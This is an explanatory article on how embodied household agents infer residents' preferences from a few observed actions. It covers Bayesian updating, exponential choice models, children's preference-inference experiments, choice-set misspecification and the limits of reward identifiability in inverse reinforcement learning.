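# Inferring household preferences from a few observed actions: how embodied agents do it and why it remains hard

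## What a household robot has to infer, and from what

In household robotics, preference inference is the problem of working out from a person's behaviour how they like everyday things done. It arises for any embodied agent, meaning a real or simulated robot that perceives a physical scene and acts in it. An agent may be able to wash, cut and carry well, and still do a chore in a way that irritates the person who asked for it.

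*Inferring the Unspoken* (2026), by Xu, Yang and colleagues, uses the request "prepare an apple" as an example. Four apples lie in a bowl, one of them bruised. The request doesn't specify which apple to take, whether to wash, peel or cut it, how thick to make the slices, or where to put the plate. An instruction is underspecified when several different actions would satisfy it. "Clean the kitchen" is even more underspecified, since it leaves open where things belong, which pans need washing by hand and what to do first.

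Tests of physical skill tend not to require a robot to infer preferences. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, rated bedroom tidying as "validated in lab" and as one of the two household tasks closest to real use. Its version of the task allows someone to show or tell the robot where each category of item belongs. Without that help, the robot would have to find out where a particular person keeps items such as books.

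### Why people leave so much unsaid

The usual explanation comes from the study of language. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation is cooperative, and that speakers give only about as much information as the exchange needs. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf had earlier proposed a principle of least effort, which holds that people settle into whatever way of doing things, including talking, takes the least work. Both accounts predict that speakers will omit what they expect the listener to supply. For example, someone who has asked the same partner for an apple every morning for ten years does not say whether to peel it.

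Such omissions save time and usually do little harm between people. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) measured the effect in a time-pressured task in which a computer gave spoken alerts to people. Alerts that named their object in full lasted 2.8 seconds on average, and underspecified ones lasted 1.7 seconds. After an underspecified alert, participants' first click was still correct 92.7% of the time, because they could work out which object was meant from the situation and what they already knew. A robot new to a home can observe the situation but has very little of this background knowledge.

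Language models handle the situational part fairly well. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), every model tested drew the expected inference from underspecified building instructions without any examples. But a kitchen may contain no clue about whether its owner eats the peel. Xu and colleagues argue that when the context isn't informative enough, current agents use generic defaults and miss what is specific to the user.

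Silence is also ambiguous. *Position* (2026), an essay on natural and formal languages, points out that turning an ordinary request into a precise specification can mean either making a hidden constraint explicit or choosing among options to which the speaker was indifferent. A person who doesn't mention slice thickness may assume the right thickness is obvious or may not care. The request is worded the same way in both cases, but the robot should look for evidence of a preference in the first and proceed with the task in the second.

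People may say more to a machine than they would to each other. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) studied 750 instructions, collected by showing participants short videos of a robot at work and asking how they would naturally communicate what they wanted. (VLA stands for vision-language-action, a type of model that turns images and an instruction into robot movements.) The researchers framed the exercise as one person talking to another because they expected people addressing a robot to become literal and procedural. That is a reason for some caution in applying Grice to robots. Still, few people would explain everything about how they run their kitchen, even to a machine.

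Even if talking took no effort, people might not have a ready preference to report. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic have argued that people often construct preferences as they choose. Xu and colleagues take this as a reason to treat behaviour as the main evidence, but if choosing partly creates the preference, the first few choices may be a poor guide to later ones.

### Preferences and their look-alikes

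A preference here means a person's lasting tendency to favour one acceptable way of doing something over another. Much of what people do at home has other causes. Suppose a robot sees a resident put a box of eggs on the pantry shelf even though there is a fridge beside it. At least five explanations fit, and they lead to different predictions for another day.

| Explanation | Why the eggs are on the shelf | What a later day would show |
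|---|---|---|
| Preference | She likes to cook with eggs at room temperature | New eggs go on the shelf even with the fridge half empty |
| Goal of the moment | She means to bake in an hour | The leftover eggs go in the fridge |
| Habit | She has always reached for that shelf and has no view on the matter | She does it again, but does not mind finding the eggs in the fridge |
| Physical constraint | The fridge is full | The eggs move once there is space |
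| General norm | Nearly everyone where she lives keeps eggs out of the fridge | Her neighbours' eggs are on the shelf too |

Goals and constraints are easier to rule out than habits, because they lapse when circumstances change, and a second or third observation may reveal the change. A habit repeats just as a preference does, and only the person's reaction to the alternative distinguishes the two. Confusing them is often harmless, since someone who doesn't care where the eggs go won't object if the robot puts them on the shelf. It matters when the habit is one the person would be glad to lose. For example, a robot that sees dishes in the sink four nights in a row may wrongly conclude that the person wants them kept there.

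An agent can also get the right answer from a norm without learning anything about the person. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (Li and Du, 2026) sorts objects by rigidity, roughly how firmly convention fixes an object's place. In blinded comparisons, people favoured a search plan tailored to the resident mainly for objects of low rigidity. For objects that nearly everyone keeps in the same spot, a plan based on where people generally keep them worked well. Personal evidence is therefore most useful where convention is weak, and a robot with only a few observations would benefit from focusing them on those objects.

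The overlap also misleads evaluators. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday exchanges between robots and people, addresses this by reversing the household rules in 11 episodes that depended on them and changing the scoring to match. A model that succeeds on the original episodes but fails on the reversed ones was probably following custom rather than the household's rules. The robots in this test are told the rules, which is easier than inferring them, but the same check would work for preferences that a robot has to infer from behaviour.

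A robot needs to know facts about particular objects, such as who owns them, as well as people's preferences. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot asked to "put my cup back". The robot may recognise every cup on the table and still not know which one the speaker means or where it goes. Until it knows whose cup it is, it cannot apply anything it has learned about where that person likes cups kept.

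### The evidence, and why a home yields little of it

In this research, a demonstration is a recorded episode of behaviour that an agent learns from, whether or not the person meant to teach. The obvious form is video, which shows what the person did and in what order. Order matters for some preferences, such as wiping the counter before putting the shopping down. But much of what the video records is irrelevant to the preference, including the viewpoint, the lighting and the look of a particular apple. If the preference is for rinsing apples, the rinse may last only two seconds.

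The first commercial home robots show why little such footage exists. In autumn 2026, the humanoid cleaners that Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sent into homes still had remote human pilots, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). The company said the robots could already vacuum and mop unaided, but the service had completed only a couple of hundred visits. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, had earlier told CBS News, in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, that the robot "doesn't know where to vacuum" and that mostly humans directed this.

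Tau charges little for its cleanings because it wants the video, and it keeps the unblurred footage indefinitely unless a customer asks for deletion. Before the robots came, a MarketWatch reporter put away the mail and taped paper over personal photographs, and she kept the robots out of the bedroom and bathroom (*Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?*, 2026). Many customers will presumably do something similar. This makes preferences harder to learn from the recordings, which then show a home rearranged for the visit and leave out the rooms where people are most particular.

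A written log of actions (open fridge, take apple, rinse, cut) would avoid much of the trouble with pictures because it contains only the steps. Xu and colleagues use such logs alongside video in their benchmark because a simulator can produce them without error. In a real home, software has to reconstruct the log from cameras or other sensors. If it misses a rinse, the log will look the same as one from a person who does not wash fruit.

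The state of a room is easier to record. A robot can look at the shelves once and see the results of dozens of past decisions about where things go. Hu and colleagues describe methods that learn from such arrangements, from their history, and from watching who carries which object. But a shelf does not show who put the jar there or whether that person was in a hurry. The state of a room also cannot show the order in which tasks were done, because a clean counter looks the same whether someone wiped it before or after unpacking the shopping. Repeated observations can also add little new information. If nobody moves the jars for a month, looking at the shelf every day adds very little to what the robot learned from the first look.

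Corrections are probably the most specific evidence of what a resident prefers. When she moves a plate from the desk, where the robot has just put it, to the table, she rejects one option and picks another while the rest of the scene stays the same. But the robot has to make a mistake first, and the resident has to notice it and care enough to fix it. The robot also can't rely on getting many corrections, because a household is more likely to switch it off than to correct it fifty times.

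People can also teach robots deliberately. *PARAssist* (2026), a system for handling ambiguous requests, builds on earlier work in which robots learned from written examples of where things go, from choices between pairs of options, and from passively watching someone do their part of making a pizza. Deliberate teaching puts the burden on the user. Hu and colleagues observe that the user has to pick an object, start the exchange and decide what is worth explaining, usually without knowing what the robot has already learned.

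### From behaviour to an estimate

To reason about preferences, an agent needs a way to represent them. Many methods begin with features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour or outcome that a person may care about. For a cup of coffee on a desk, these could include its distance from the laptop and its distance from the person's hand. A reward function then gives each outcome or course of action a number that represents how much the person prefers it. One person's function might add two points for every ten centimetres between cup and laptop and subtract one for every ten centimetres between cup and hand. Methods that infer such a function from behaviour are called inverse reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues instead write the preference as a sentence, such as "wash fruit before eating", which is easier for a person to check but has no built-in way to express how much the washing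 matters.

In either form the agent starts with several candidate preferences and a probability for each. Its probabilities before it takes the observed behaviour into account are the prior, and those afterwards are the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(preference | behaviour) = P(behaviour | preference) × P(preference) ÷ P(behaviour)

The vertical bar means "given". On the right, P(preference) is the prior, and P(behaviour | preference) is the probability that a person with that preference would have acted as this person did. That probability comes from a choice model, an assumption about how preferences produce actions. P(behaviour) is the probability of the behaviour across all the candidate preferences, and dividing by it makes the resulting probabilities add up to one.

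In an invented example of the rule, a robot starts with a 0.50 probability that a resident has a lasting preference for washed fruit. People with the preference wash an apple nine times in ten, and people without it wash one three times in ten, when it looks dirty. One wash raises the probability to 0.75, a second to 0.90 and a third to 0.96. This rapid rise depends heavily on how often people without the preference wash apples. If they do so eight times in ten because it is customary, the same three washes raise the probability only to 0.59. The calculation also treats each wash as separate evidence, but three apples that someone rinses together for one pie are closer to a single observation.

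Xu and colleagues split the task into two steps. The agent first finds the most probable preference given the demonstrations, the instruction and the scene, then plans the most probable actions given that preference. This is convenient, but it discards the agent's uncertainty about the preference. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.51 to one preference and 0.49 to another will plan as if it were certain of the first, and will have no reason to ask which is right.

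The full inference has several stages. The agent first has to work out the choice set, meaning what the person could have done when they chose, and how strongly the choice supports one preference over another. It must then consider whether other preferences would have led to the same actions. If no amount of behaviour could distinguish two preferences, the preference is not identifiable, and the agent has to rely on its prior assumptions to choose between them. Next, the agent has to extend what it learned from apples in one kitchen to pears in another, and turn the result into a plan it can carry out. If too much doubt remains, it can ask the person, perhaps with a preference query, in which the person picks the option they prefer from two or more. It also has to store the answer and be ready to revise it, since a resident who peels her apples this month may have stopped by spring.

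## How a single choice counts as evidence of a preference

The washing example took it as given that people who prefer washed fruit wash an apple nine times in ten. A choice model calculates such probabilities from what each option is worth to the person. The most common one scores each option by its reward minus its cost, and makes an option exponentially more likely as its score rises:

P(option) = exp(β × (reward − cost)) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × (reward − cost)) over all available options)

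Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Cost covers whatever the person gives up, such as time or the effort of walking across the kitchen. Psychologists and economists call reward minus cost the option's utility. The division makes the probabilities add up to one and brings the rejected options into the calculation.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out a choice rule of this type in 1959, and economists have long applied a version of it, the logit model, to consumer choices. Roboticists usually name the rule after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for how particles spread across energy levels has the same mathematical form.

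The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person takes the better option. Suppose one option scores 2 points more than the other. With β at 0, the person takes each half the time whatever the scores, so the choice is no evidence of a preference. With β at 1, the person takes the better one 88% of the time, and with β at 3, more than 99%. For a given β, only the gap between the scores matters, so someone choosing between two fruits they love behaves just like someone choosing between two they barely tolerate if the gap is the same.

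Researchers explain the randomness in people's choices in different ways. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, treat it as a stand-in for things an observer can't see, such as a wish for variety or a worry about calories. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, attribute it to people's imprecise estimates of their own costs and rewards, which lead to mistakes mainly when two options are close in value. The explanation affects how much a second observation adds. Errors in people's estimates should vary from day to day, but a hidden cause such as a sore tooth may lead someone to choose the same soft fruit all week. In that case, a week of choices provides little more evidence of a preference than a single choice.

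The rule also assumes that people weigh every feature of every option, and it makes no allowance for mistakes that always go the same way. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman warned in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) that such mistakes can lead an observer to infer the wrong preference.

### The same apple in three places

In an invented example, a robot watches someone take an apple when a pear is also available. The robot assigns a prior of one third to each of three possibilities: the person likes apples (an apple is worth 2 and a pear 0), is indifferent (both are worth 0), or likes pears (an apple is worth 0 and a pear 2). β is 1. Fetching a fruit from across the room subtracts 2 from its value, and reaching for one close by subtracts nothing.

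Suppose both fruits are close by. For someone who likes apples, the apple scores 2 and the pear 0. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the probability of taking the apple is 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 0.88. For an indifferent person it is 0.50, and for someone who likes pears it is 1 ÷ 8.39, or 0.12. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by the prior of one third, which gives 0.294, 0.167 and 0.040. Their sum, 0.50, is the overall probability of seeing the apple taken, and dividing each by it gives posteriors of 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08.

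Moving one of the fruits across the room lowers that fruit's score by 2 under all three hypotheses. The table shows the same calculation for each arrangement. In each cell, the number before the arrow is the probability that a person who fits the hypothesis would take the apple, and the number after it is the posterior probability of that hypothesis once the robot has seen the person take it.

| Where the fruit was | Likes apples | Indifferent | Likes pears |
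|---|---|---|---|
| Apple near, pear far | 0.98 → 0.42 | 0.88 → 0.37 | 0.50 → 0.21 |
| Both near | 0.88 → 0.59 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.12 → 0.08 |
| Apple far, pear near | 0.50 → 0.78 | 0.12 → 0.19 | 0.02 → 0.03 |

Taking the near apple hardly changes the robot's estimate, because an indifferent person would usually do the same and someone who likes pears would do it half the time. Walking past a pear to reach the apple is much stronger evidence. If the apple were the only option, everyone would take it and the posterior would equal the prior. A log of actions would record "take apple" in all three cases. An agent that stores only the action therefore loses much of the evidence, which lies in the effort the person made and the options they left behind.

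The result also depends on β, which the robot rarely knows. A wrong guess about β distorts the inference most when the behaviour looks most revealing. Fetching the far apple raises the probability that the person likes apples to more than 0.99 if β is 3, but only to 0.46 if β is 0.3. Fetching the near apple is weak evidence even if the person chooses very consistently, with posteriors of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 when β is 3.

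### What effort reveals

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people interpret one another in this way from early childhood, assuming that others act to get as much reward as possible for as little cost, and reasoning backwards from an action to the costs and rewards behind it. The researchers call this the naïve utility calculus. "Naïve" means that it is an everyday theory of how people act, which can be useful even where it is wrong about how they decide. In the formal version, a plan's utility is its total reward minus the total cost of its actions. A person picks among plans by the exponential rule, and an observer inverts that rule to estimate costs and rewards together.

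One prediction is that an action that takes more effort is stronger evidence about the reward, as with the far apple. When someone declines to act, the evidence is stronger if the action would have been easy. A resident who won't climb to the attic for the good tablecloth may still like it a lot, but one who leaves it folded on a chair beside the table probably doesn't want it. A robot could learn from such omissions, but only if it notices which actions people could have taken and didn't.

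Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, tested whether children take costs into account. Five- and six-year-olds met a puppet, Ernie, who climbed a 30-centimetre box easily and a 62-centimetre box slowly and out of breath. When a paper banana and a paper watermelon slice were both on the short box, Ernie chose the banana. When the banana was moved to the tall box, he chose the watermelon. The experimenters swapped the fruits' roles for some children. Ernie had picked each fruit once, so a child who only counted picks would have no reason to favour either. Twelve of the 16 children named the fruit he chose when both were equally easy to reach.

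The exponential rule gives a similar result. With the values from the apple example and a penalty of 2 for the tall box, the probabilities after both choices are 0.44 that Ernie likes bananas, 0.44 that he is indifferent and 0.12 that he prefers watermelon.

In a control condition, the fruits lay beside the boxes, so neither was harder to get. Seven of 16 children picked the fruit that Ernie had chosen when both lay by the short box, about what guessing would produce. The groups were small, and guessing would give 12 or more correct answers about 4% of the time. The experimenter also helped the children by telling them that the tall box was hard and made Ernie tired.

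A household robot has to estimate for itself how much effort an action takes, and this differs between people. One resident may easily reach a top shelf that another needs a stepladder to reach. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that someone who jumps a wall for a biscuit may love biscuits or may simply find walls easy to jump. An observer who already knows how much the person likes biscuits can better estimate the effort, and vice versa. In the researchers' next experiment, two puppets made identical choices and neither tried the tall box. Children who knew which treats each puppet liked could usually work out which one couldn't climb.

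### What rejected options reveal

*Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010) reports the best-known experiment on rejected options. Three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five toys of one kind, such as red discs, out of a box. The box held only red discs for some children, half red discs and half blue flowers for others, and only 18% discs for a third group. The experimenter then put out a disc, a flower and an unfamiliar toy and asked the child to select the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys.

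The squirrel took five discs in a row from each box. Children then chose the disc, on average, 0.96 times out of 2 when discs made up the whole box, 1.29 times when they made up half, and 1.67 times when they made up 18%. If the squirrel had been picking at random, it would always have drawn five discs in a row from the first box, but would have done so only about one time in 32 from the second and about one time in 5,300 from the third.

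Toddlers made a similar distinction. *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes another experiment, in which children aged 18 to 24 months watched an adult take five toys of one kind from a box and play with them happily. The children concluded that the adult preferred that kind of toy when it made up 18% of the box, but not when it made up 82%. Infants may not infer a preference at all unless they see an alternative. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* reviews earlier work in which infants who repeatedly watched an agent approach one object expected the agent to keep choosing it only if a second object had been present.

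*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) explains the squirrel results with the mixed multinomial logit, a model that economists apply to people's choices of cars, telephone services and refrigerators. Each feature of an object has a value to the chooser, an object's utility is the sum of its features' values, and the exponential rule turns utilities into choices. "Mixed" means that the values vary from person to person, following a bell curve centred on zero. A simulated learner uses that curve as its prior, updates it on the five picks by Bayes' rule, and then selects a toy as it predicts Squirrel would.

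The model came close to the children's averages, with a mean squared error of 0.008, and its one adjustable number had little influence on the fit. The one mismatch came when the box held only discs. The picks should then have been uninformative, but children still leaned towards the disc, although the difference from chance was not statistically significant. Lucas and colleagues suggest that children leaned this way because the squirrel could have left the box alone, so taking a disc implied that it preferred this to whatever else it might have done. Adding one such unseen option to the model improved the fit. They predict that the leaning would disappear if children knew that the squirrel had to take something.

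They also report an experiment that separates how often someone chooses a thing from how consistently they choose it. A puppet picked toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. Although the puppet picked B more times in total, 86% of the 31 preschoolers judged that it liked A more. The exponential rule leads to the same judgment. With β at 1, seven picks out of ten best fit a reward gap of about 0.85, the natural logarithm of 7 ÷ 3, while five out of five best fit the largest gap the prior allows. A robot that ranked mugs only by how often each leaves the cupboard would get the order wrong in a case like this.

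It is less clear that children use proportions. *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?* found that three- and four-year-olds did no better than chance when they had to use the mix of objects in boxes to judge which of two samples offered better odds. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues instead explain the squirrel results by effort. Finding a rare toy takes more searching than grabbing a common one, so a handful of rare toys is evidence that they were worth the search. Both explanations give the same order for the three boxes, but they would predict different results if the rare toys lay on top, where they would be no harder to reach than the others.

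### A harder test with 47 choices

The puppet show produced only three averages, too few to distinguish between many theories, so Jern and colleagues gave 85 university students a much more demanding task. Each student received 47 cards, each showing between one and five bags of sweets and which bag someone had taken. The chosen bag always contained a particular sweet, X. The student ranked the cards from the weakest evidence that the person liked X to the strongest. Taking X alone over a bag of four other sweets ranked as the strongest. Taking a bag of X and three other sweets over a bag with one sweet ranked near the bottom, because almost anyone would do that. Half the students saw the same choices with electric shocks in place of sweets and judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

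The main model added up the value of the sweets in each bag, applied the exponential rule with β set to 1, and inverted it with Bayes' rule. It then ordered the cards either by the average estimated value of X or by the probability that X was the person's favourite. Jern and colleagues compared it with simpler models. The table shows the rank correlation between each model's order and the students' average order, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse.

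| How the model ordered the cards | Sweets | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated value of X | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability that X is the favourite | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| How likely the choice is for someone whose favourite is X | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| How surprising the choice is overall | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Weighted list of up to ten surface features, on unseen cards | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The models in the third and fourth rows each use only part of Bayes' rule. Someone whose favourite is X is more likely to take it from two options than from three, because there are fewer alternatives. A model based only on that probability therefore treats the choice from three as weaker evidence, although the person turned down more options. If all four bags contain X, choosing any particular one is fairly surprising but gives no evidence of a preference for X. A model based only on surprise would still count it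 as evidence. The full rule avoids both errors because it compares how likely the choice is for someone who likes X with how likely it is for people in general.

The last row represents an older approach in psychology, which bases judgments directly on visible features, such as the number of sweets in the chosen bag or the number of bags rejected. Even after Jern and his colleagues fitted the weights of these features to the students' rankings, this approach did worse on new cards than the main model, which had no fitted weights. But for shocks, a single feature matched or beat the main model for 21 of 39 students, though the best feature varied from student to student.

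The experiment is strong evidence that people infer preferences by inverting some sensible model of choice, but it does little to show which model they use. When the researchers replaced the exponential formula with a simple linear rule, the correlation for sweets fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. The correlation for shocks fell from 0.90 to 0.71, but the probit model, another standard rule, matched the exponential formula there.

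Two follow-up experiments tested parts of the theory. In one, participants compared how much two people liked a sweet, X. The first person chose a bag containing only X over two bags of one sweet each. The second chose a bag containing X and another sweet over two bags of two sweets each. Older theories could not settle this case, because a smaller chosen bag suggests a stronger liking for X, but so does a larger number of rejected sweets. The exponential model predicts a slightly stronger liking in the person who took X alone, and participants agreed. The other experiment tested whether people expect others always to choose what they value most. If they did, seeing the same choice repeated would give them no further evidence of preference. All eight comparisons, including those with repeated choices, contradicted this. People therefore seem to expect some randomness in choices, as a finite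 β implies.

All these experiments measure what observers conclude, but none checks those conclusions against a real chooser's preferences. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, give a reason to worry that the conclusions may be wrong. They had language models judge pairs of the same 47 choices and combined the answers into rankings. When prompted to reason step by step, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced a ranking for sweets that correlated 0.97 with the human one, compared with 0.65 without that prompt. The researchers then asked the models to predict people's recorded choices in almost 10,000 pairs of gambles. GPT-4o's predictions, again with step-by-step reasoning, correlated 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices correlated only 0.48 with that rule.

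These were models from spring 2024, and a bet of a few dollars isn't much like putting away the shopping. But if the same tendency carries over to the home, an agent built on such a model would behave as if β were too high. It would treat someone walking past the pears once as nearly conclusive evidence of their preference. People might not notice the mistake because they tend to make it too.

### When the robot has the options wrong

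In every experiment so far, the observer could see what the person was choosing from. In a home, the choice set depends on what the person could reach, knew about and had time for, and a camera records little of this. Suppose someone takes an apple on three mornings, and the robot assumes that a pear was equally close each time. With the values used earlier, its probability that the person likes apples rises from 0.33 to 0.84. If the pears were behind the milk, where the person never saw them, those choices gave no evidence about which fruit the person prefers. Someone who loves pears would also have taken the apples, but the robot now assigns a probability of 0.002 to the person loving pears. More mornings like these would make it more certain that the person likes apples.

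Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They measured the damage in a simple simulation. A person crossed a grid with lava on some squares, taking the best path from a limited set. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The robot inferred a reward function from that path but assumed the person had chosen from a different set. The researchers then calculated regret, the number of points the robot loses by acting on that inference instead of the one it would have made from the right set. The table gives the average regret for each kind of error.

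| The robot's list of options | The person could take the best path | Only the robot's list had the best path |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options | 0.04 | Cannot happen |
| Has all the real options and some extra ones | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Leaves out some real options and adds others | −0.001 | 2.06 |

In each of the five cases the median regret was zero, so the mistake usually didn't change what the robot did. The average of 2.06 comes from a few large losses, the worst of almost 25 points. These happened when the person chose the better of two bad paths, but the robot's list left out the rejected path and included several good ones. The chosen path was then the worst on the list, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long paths through lava.

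A resident with only bruised apples picks the least bruised one from a bowl. If the robot has wrongly recorded fresh apples in the drawer and has not detected the worse ones in the bowl, it may infer that the resident prefers bruised apples.

It is particularly hard to decide whether the list of options should include not doing the task. Adding an unseen alternative improved the account of the squirrel experiment. In another of the grid simulations, the robot assumed that the person had considered stopping short of the goal to avoid the lava, but the person had only considered paths that reached the goal. That assumption alone led to a loss of 0.67 points. Similarly, a robot in the kitchen can't easily tell whether someone cooking dinner thought of ordering in.

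Near-duplicates cause problems even when the robot sees every option. Suppose a bowl holds five identical pears and one apple. If the robot counts each pear as a separate option, seeing a person take the apple raises the probability that they like apples to 0.76, compared with 0.59 if there were only one pear. That is reasonable if the person reached into the bowl without looking. But if they decided between apple and pear before reaching, their choice gives the same evidence however many pears there are. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, because painting half the buses another colour does not give a commuter a new alternative to driving. Jern and colleagues acknowledge that their model would get the commuter's case wrong, and note that other choice rules can treat similar options as substitutes. Kitchens often contain matching plates and mugs, so a robot would need to decide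 what counts as one option before applying the formula.

The robot can detect some of these errors. If a person does something that wasn't on its list, the list was wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default behaviour. When the action is on the list, the robot can't detect a mistake from the observation. The researchers suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since a longer list is less likely to omit the bad alternatives that the person rejected. But extra options still caused an average loss of 0.23 points when one of them was better than anything the person could do. They drew most of their sets of options at random, whereas people in a kitchen tend to overlook particular things, such as whatever is behind the milk. They also propose that the robot check a doubtful list with the person. In the pear example, it would only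 have to ask whether the person knew there were pears.

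## Why the same behaviour fits several preferences

A robot may be unable to tell what a person prefers even when it knows every option they had. Sometimes it has just seen too little, such as the person washing one or two apples, and watching for longer will show what they prefer.

More observation doesn't help when two preferences lead to the same behaviour. P(behaviour | preference) is equal for both, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio between their probabilities. A robot that starts out thinking one of them twice as likely as the other will still think so after ten years of observation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post, makes this point about scientific theories. No data can separate two theories that make identical predictions, and a scientist can use either one to make them. But a household robot also has to act, and two preferences that produce the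 same behaviour in the resident may call for different behaviour from the robot.

### What choices leave open

Some of this ambiguity is trivial, since adding five points to every option's score doesn't change which one a person prefers. The ambiguity is more serious when an action has uncertain results or leads to further choices.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data. They suppose that the observer knows how a person would act in every situation and ask which reward functions fit under each of the field's three most common choice models. The first assumes that the person always takes a best action. The second, Boltzmann rationality, is the exponential rule with an action's score including everything that follows from it. In the third, maximal causal entropy, the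 person seeks reward but also gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, which roughly captures how people avoid plans that a single slip would ruin.

For the two models that allow randomness, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour determines the reward function except for two kinds of change. One kind moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same. In an invented example, a resident dries glasses on a rack by the window, where the cat knocks over one in ten. If she does not mind the breakages, using the rack might be worth 1 point to her whatever happens. If she does mind, a glass that stays up might be worth 2 points and a fallen one −8. The average is 1 in both cases, since 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. If drying the glasses in a cupboard is worth 0 and β is 1, she uses the rack 73% of the time either way. Observing more of her choices would therefore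 not show whether she minds the breakages. Her reaction when a glass fell might show it, but the analysis uses only her choices.

The other change, potential shaping, moves reward between earlier and later steps:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the two reward functions, s is the situation before action a, and s′ is the situation after it. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ (gamma), which is between 0 and 1. Φ (phi) is any function that assigns a number to each situation. In effect, the person gains a bonus on entering a situation and loses it on leaving.

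Suppose someone can carry the shopping from the door straight to the pantry, which earns 1 point, or put it on the counter first, which earns nothing at either step. If reaching the counter instead earns 18 points and leaving it loses 20, then with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the later loss counts as 0.9 × 20 = 18 when seen from the door. The detour is still worth nothing, so the person still goes straight to the pantry.

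*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes this limit to the choice model rather than to a weakness in any particular estimation method. Researchers can still settle on a single answer by adding a rule, such as fixing some rewards at zero, but the rule is a convention and adds no evidence about the person. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how such a rule picks out one reward function from all those that fit the observed behaviour.

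This ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing in the scene changes. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the two random models, all the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank all courses of action in the same order. Whichever one the robot adopts, it will put the glasses on the rack and take the shopping straight to the pantry.

A person who always takes a best action reveals less, because they never show how they rank the actions they don't take. If they also settle ties the same way every time, the observer can't even tell which other actions are equally good. For example, a resident who always hangs her coat on the left hook may be just as happy with the right one.

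### When the scene changes

Suppose the resident gets a second cat, and half the glasses on the rack now fall. If she doesn't mind them falling, the rack is still worth 1 point. If she does, it is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −3 points, and she would use the cupboard 95% of the time. A robot that learned from the old arrangement has no evidence about whether to use the rack or the cupboard.

The robot in the shopping example can choose wrongly if it discounts the future differently from the person. With γ at 0.8, the detour is worth 18 − 0.8 × 20 = 2 points, more than the direct trip. The robot would therefore stop at the counter, although it learned from someone who preferred not to.

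Skalse and Abate show that if the consequences of actions differ even slightly in the new scene, some of the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour will rank courses of action there in nearly opposite orders. The same is true for any difference in the discount factor γ, unless a person's actions have no effect on what happens next.

This is a worst case, and the reward functions that produce it can be very odd. Few people have preferences that match a reward of 18 points for putting a bag on a counter and a penalty of 20 for picking it up again. Skalse and Abate point out that some of the ambiguity disappears if the robot considers only certain kinds of reward function. For example, if rewards can depend on the situation and the action but not on the outcome, the two explanations of the drying rack become the same. But such a restriction helps only if the person's real preference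 satisfies it, and a dislike of broken glasses does not, because it depends on the outcome.

Watching the person in different situations is a better remedy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that observations from several environments can guarantee that an agent behaves well in new ones, even if the reward function remains partly unknown. The same actions must have sufficiently different effects in those environments. A robot may therefore learn more from a few unusual days than from another month of ordinary ones. In the example, seeing where the resident dries her glasses after the second cat arrives would soon show whether she minds breakages, provided that her preference hasn't changed.

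### When the person does not follow the assumed rule

The discussion so far assumes that the robot has the right model of how people choose. Real people don't follow any of the three models exactly, and researchers call this mismatch misspecification. How much it matters depends on what the robot needs to know.

Skalse and Abate prove that a robot that needs to know only the best action in each situation will find it by assuming Boltzmann rationality, as long as the person takes that action more often than any other and takes every other action at least occasionally. The robot will therefore learn the right drawer for the scissors even if someone returns them there only four times in ten and to each of three wrong drawers twice in ten. But if someone usually gives in to a temptation they would rather resist, the robot will infer that they prefer the worse option, because they choose it more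 often.

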